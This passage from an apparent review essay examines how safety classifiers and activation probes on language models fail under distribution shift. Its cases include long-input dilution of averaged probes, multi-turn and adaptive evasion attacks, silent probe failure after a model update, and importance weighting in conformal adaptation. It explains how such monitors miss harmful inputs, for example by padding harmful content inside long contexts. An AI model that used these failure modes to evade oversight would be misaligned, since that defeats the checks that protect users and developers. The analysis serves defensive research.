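| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 8.6 | 13.5 | 6.1 | 0.7 |

A linear probe fails on long inputs because it scores every token and takes the average. Suppose the probe flags any input with an average above zero, and harmful tokens score 8 while all others score −1. If 200 of 1,000 tokens are harmful, the average is 0.8 and the probe flags the input. If the same 200 harmful tokens appear in an input of 100,000, the average is −0.98 and the probe doesn't flag it. An attention probe learns which tokens should count for more, but it still averages over the whole input.

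The windowed probe takes an attention-weighted average over every stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest one. In the example, its score would be 8 at either length. Taking a maximum has the opposite weakness, because a longer input has more chances to cause a false alarm. If each window independently had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a false alarm, an input with 1,000 windows would cause one 0.1% of the time, and an input with 900,000 windows would cause one 59% of the time. One variant that takes the maximum over single tokens missed no long attacks but raised false alarms on 44% of long harmless inputs.

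Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad generalisation needs both a suitable architecture and varied training data. For long inputs alone, either was nearly enough. Training the ordinary attention probe on long inputs reduced its misses from 87.9% to 1.3%, but training took 22 times the resources. The windowed architecture did almost as well without any long training examples. Multi-turn attacks are better evidence that neither is sufficient, because the windowed probe was trained on such conversations and still missed a quarter of them.

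The researchers chose thresholds with a formula that counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack. This weighting suits a service where attacks are very rare, but the overall error can be low even with many missed attacks. They got the lowest overall error by passing uncertain cases, about 8% of the total, to Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the margins of error overlap widely.

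### When the model under the classifier changes

A probe depends on the internal states of a particular model, so updating the model can break the probe. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) simulated such updates in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*. They trained logistic regression to recognise toxic comments from a Qwen model's embeddings, then altered the embeddings of the test comments without retraining the classifier. At a drift of σ = 0.02, AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.50, which is no better than guessing. The classifier's average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of its errors had a confidence above 0.8, so a developer who monitored confidence could easily miss the failure.

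For random noise, the dangerous drift that Sahoo and colleagues describe as 1 to 2% of the embedding's size is much larger than that. Their formula gives the noise a standard deviation of 0.02 in each of 896 coordinates, so its length is about 0.02 × √896, or 0.6, which is 60% of the embedding's length of 1.

The paper also tests a drift that adds the same vector to every embedding, for which 2% is the right figure. This shifts all of a linear classifier's scores by the same amount, so the ranking of comments and the AUROC should stay the same, apart from a slight effect of rescaling. Yet the paper reports near-chance results when this drift is largest. The experiment makes silent failure after an update plausible, but it should be replicated with two real versions of a model before anyone relies on the 2% threshold.

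The remedy is easier than for a new scanner, because a developer can run the old labelled texts through the updated model and retrain the classifier on the new embeddings, whereas a hospital can't rescan last year's patients. This needs no new labels and, for logistic regression, little computation.

Adapting to new prompts without labels is harder. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tested conformal prediction, which returns a set of labels instead of one. The method uses labelled calibration examples to set a threshold so that the set contains the true label for a chosen share of inputs, say 90%. If the set for a prompt contains both "safe" and "harmful", or neither, the system abstains. The 90% coverage holds only while new prompts resemble the calibration examples, so under covariate shift Leong weighted those examples by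 importance, using a second classifier to estimate the weights.

For three of four safety classifiers, this step failed without warning. The embeddings have so many dimensions that the second classifier could separate old from new perfectly. Every calibration example then got a ratio close to zero, and the algorithm raised them all to the same minimum weight. Equal weights give the same threshold as no weights, so the system kept producing label sets that had not adapted.

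Compressing the embeddings to 32 dimensions before estimating the ratios made the old and new prompts overlap again. On prompts from a later period, coverage rose by 33 percentage points for Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard and by 20.5 points for Google's ShieldGemma. Leong did not test whether the fix works for other shifts.

Leong's shift monitor compares the latest 100 classifier scores with 100 earlier ones. It detected 86.8% of shifts, after about 40 prompts on average. However, the shifted streams consisted mostly of harmful prompts and the reference stream of harmless ones, so the test is easier than detecting a gradual loss of accuracy. On more varied traffic, the false alarm rate was 5.4 times as high until Leong recalibrated the monitor.

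### Which conclusions from image models carry over

The Gemini probes do not follow the "accuracy on the line" pattern seen in many image classifiers. The attention probe and the windowed probe differ by 1.4 points on short attacks and by 85 points on long ones. A developer who compared them only on short prompts would have had little reason to prefer either.

Small perturbations also look more useful here than they did for new backgrounds and viewpoints. In TPO, perturbing the prompt's embedding helped more than perturbing either of the other levels. Words with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings, so a small change to an embedding can act like replacing a word with a synonym. Similarly, the feature distance of Volpi and colleagues allows larger changes to an image than a pixel budget does. But Jian and Yang simulated prompt shift by substituting synonyms, the case that suits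 this method best. Whether the benefit extends to new topics or languages is unknown.

In language models too, robustness to natural shift is separate from robustness to deliberate attack. The windowed probe nearly eliminated the failure on long inputs, but it missed 42.5% of the prompts that an automated system wrote to evade detection, compared with 43.4% for the attention probe. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. Importance weighting was also as fragile in these embeddings as the results on large image networks suggest.

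None of these studies tests a correction for label shift, although the share of harmful requests can change quickly. Suppose a classifier detects 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts. If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, about 1% of its alarms are correct. If the rate rises to one in 100, 48% are correct, and the developer might want to respond to them differently. The label-shift calculation from domain adaptation could estimate the new rate, though attackers could distort the estimate.

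DRO for preferences also hasn't been tested on people. Developers could train on comparisons from some countries and evaluate on comparisons from others, tuning plain DPO as carefully as the robust methods. Distributional adversarial training hasn't been compared with adversarial training on fixed prompts plus ordinary translations and paraphrases of them. If this simpler method did equally well on languages and wordings absent from both training sets, developers wouldn't need a diffusion model to cover them.
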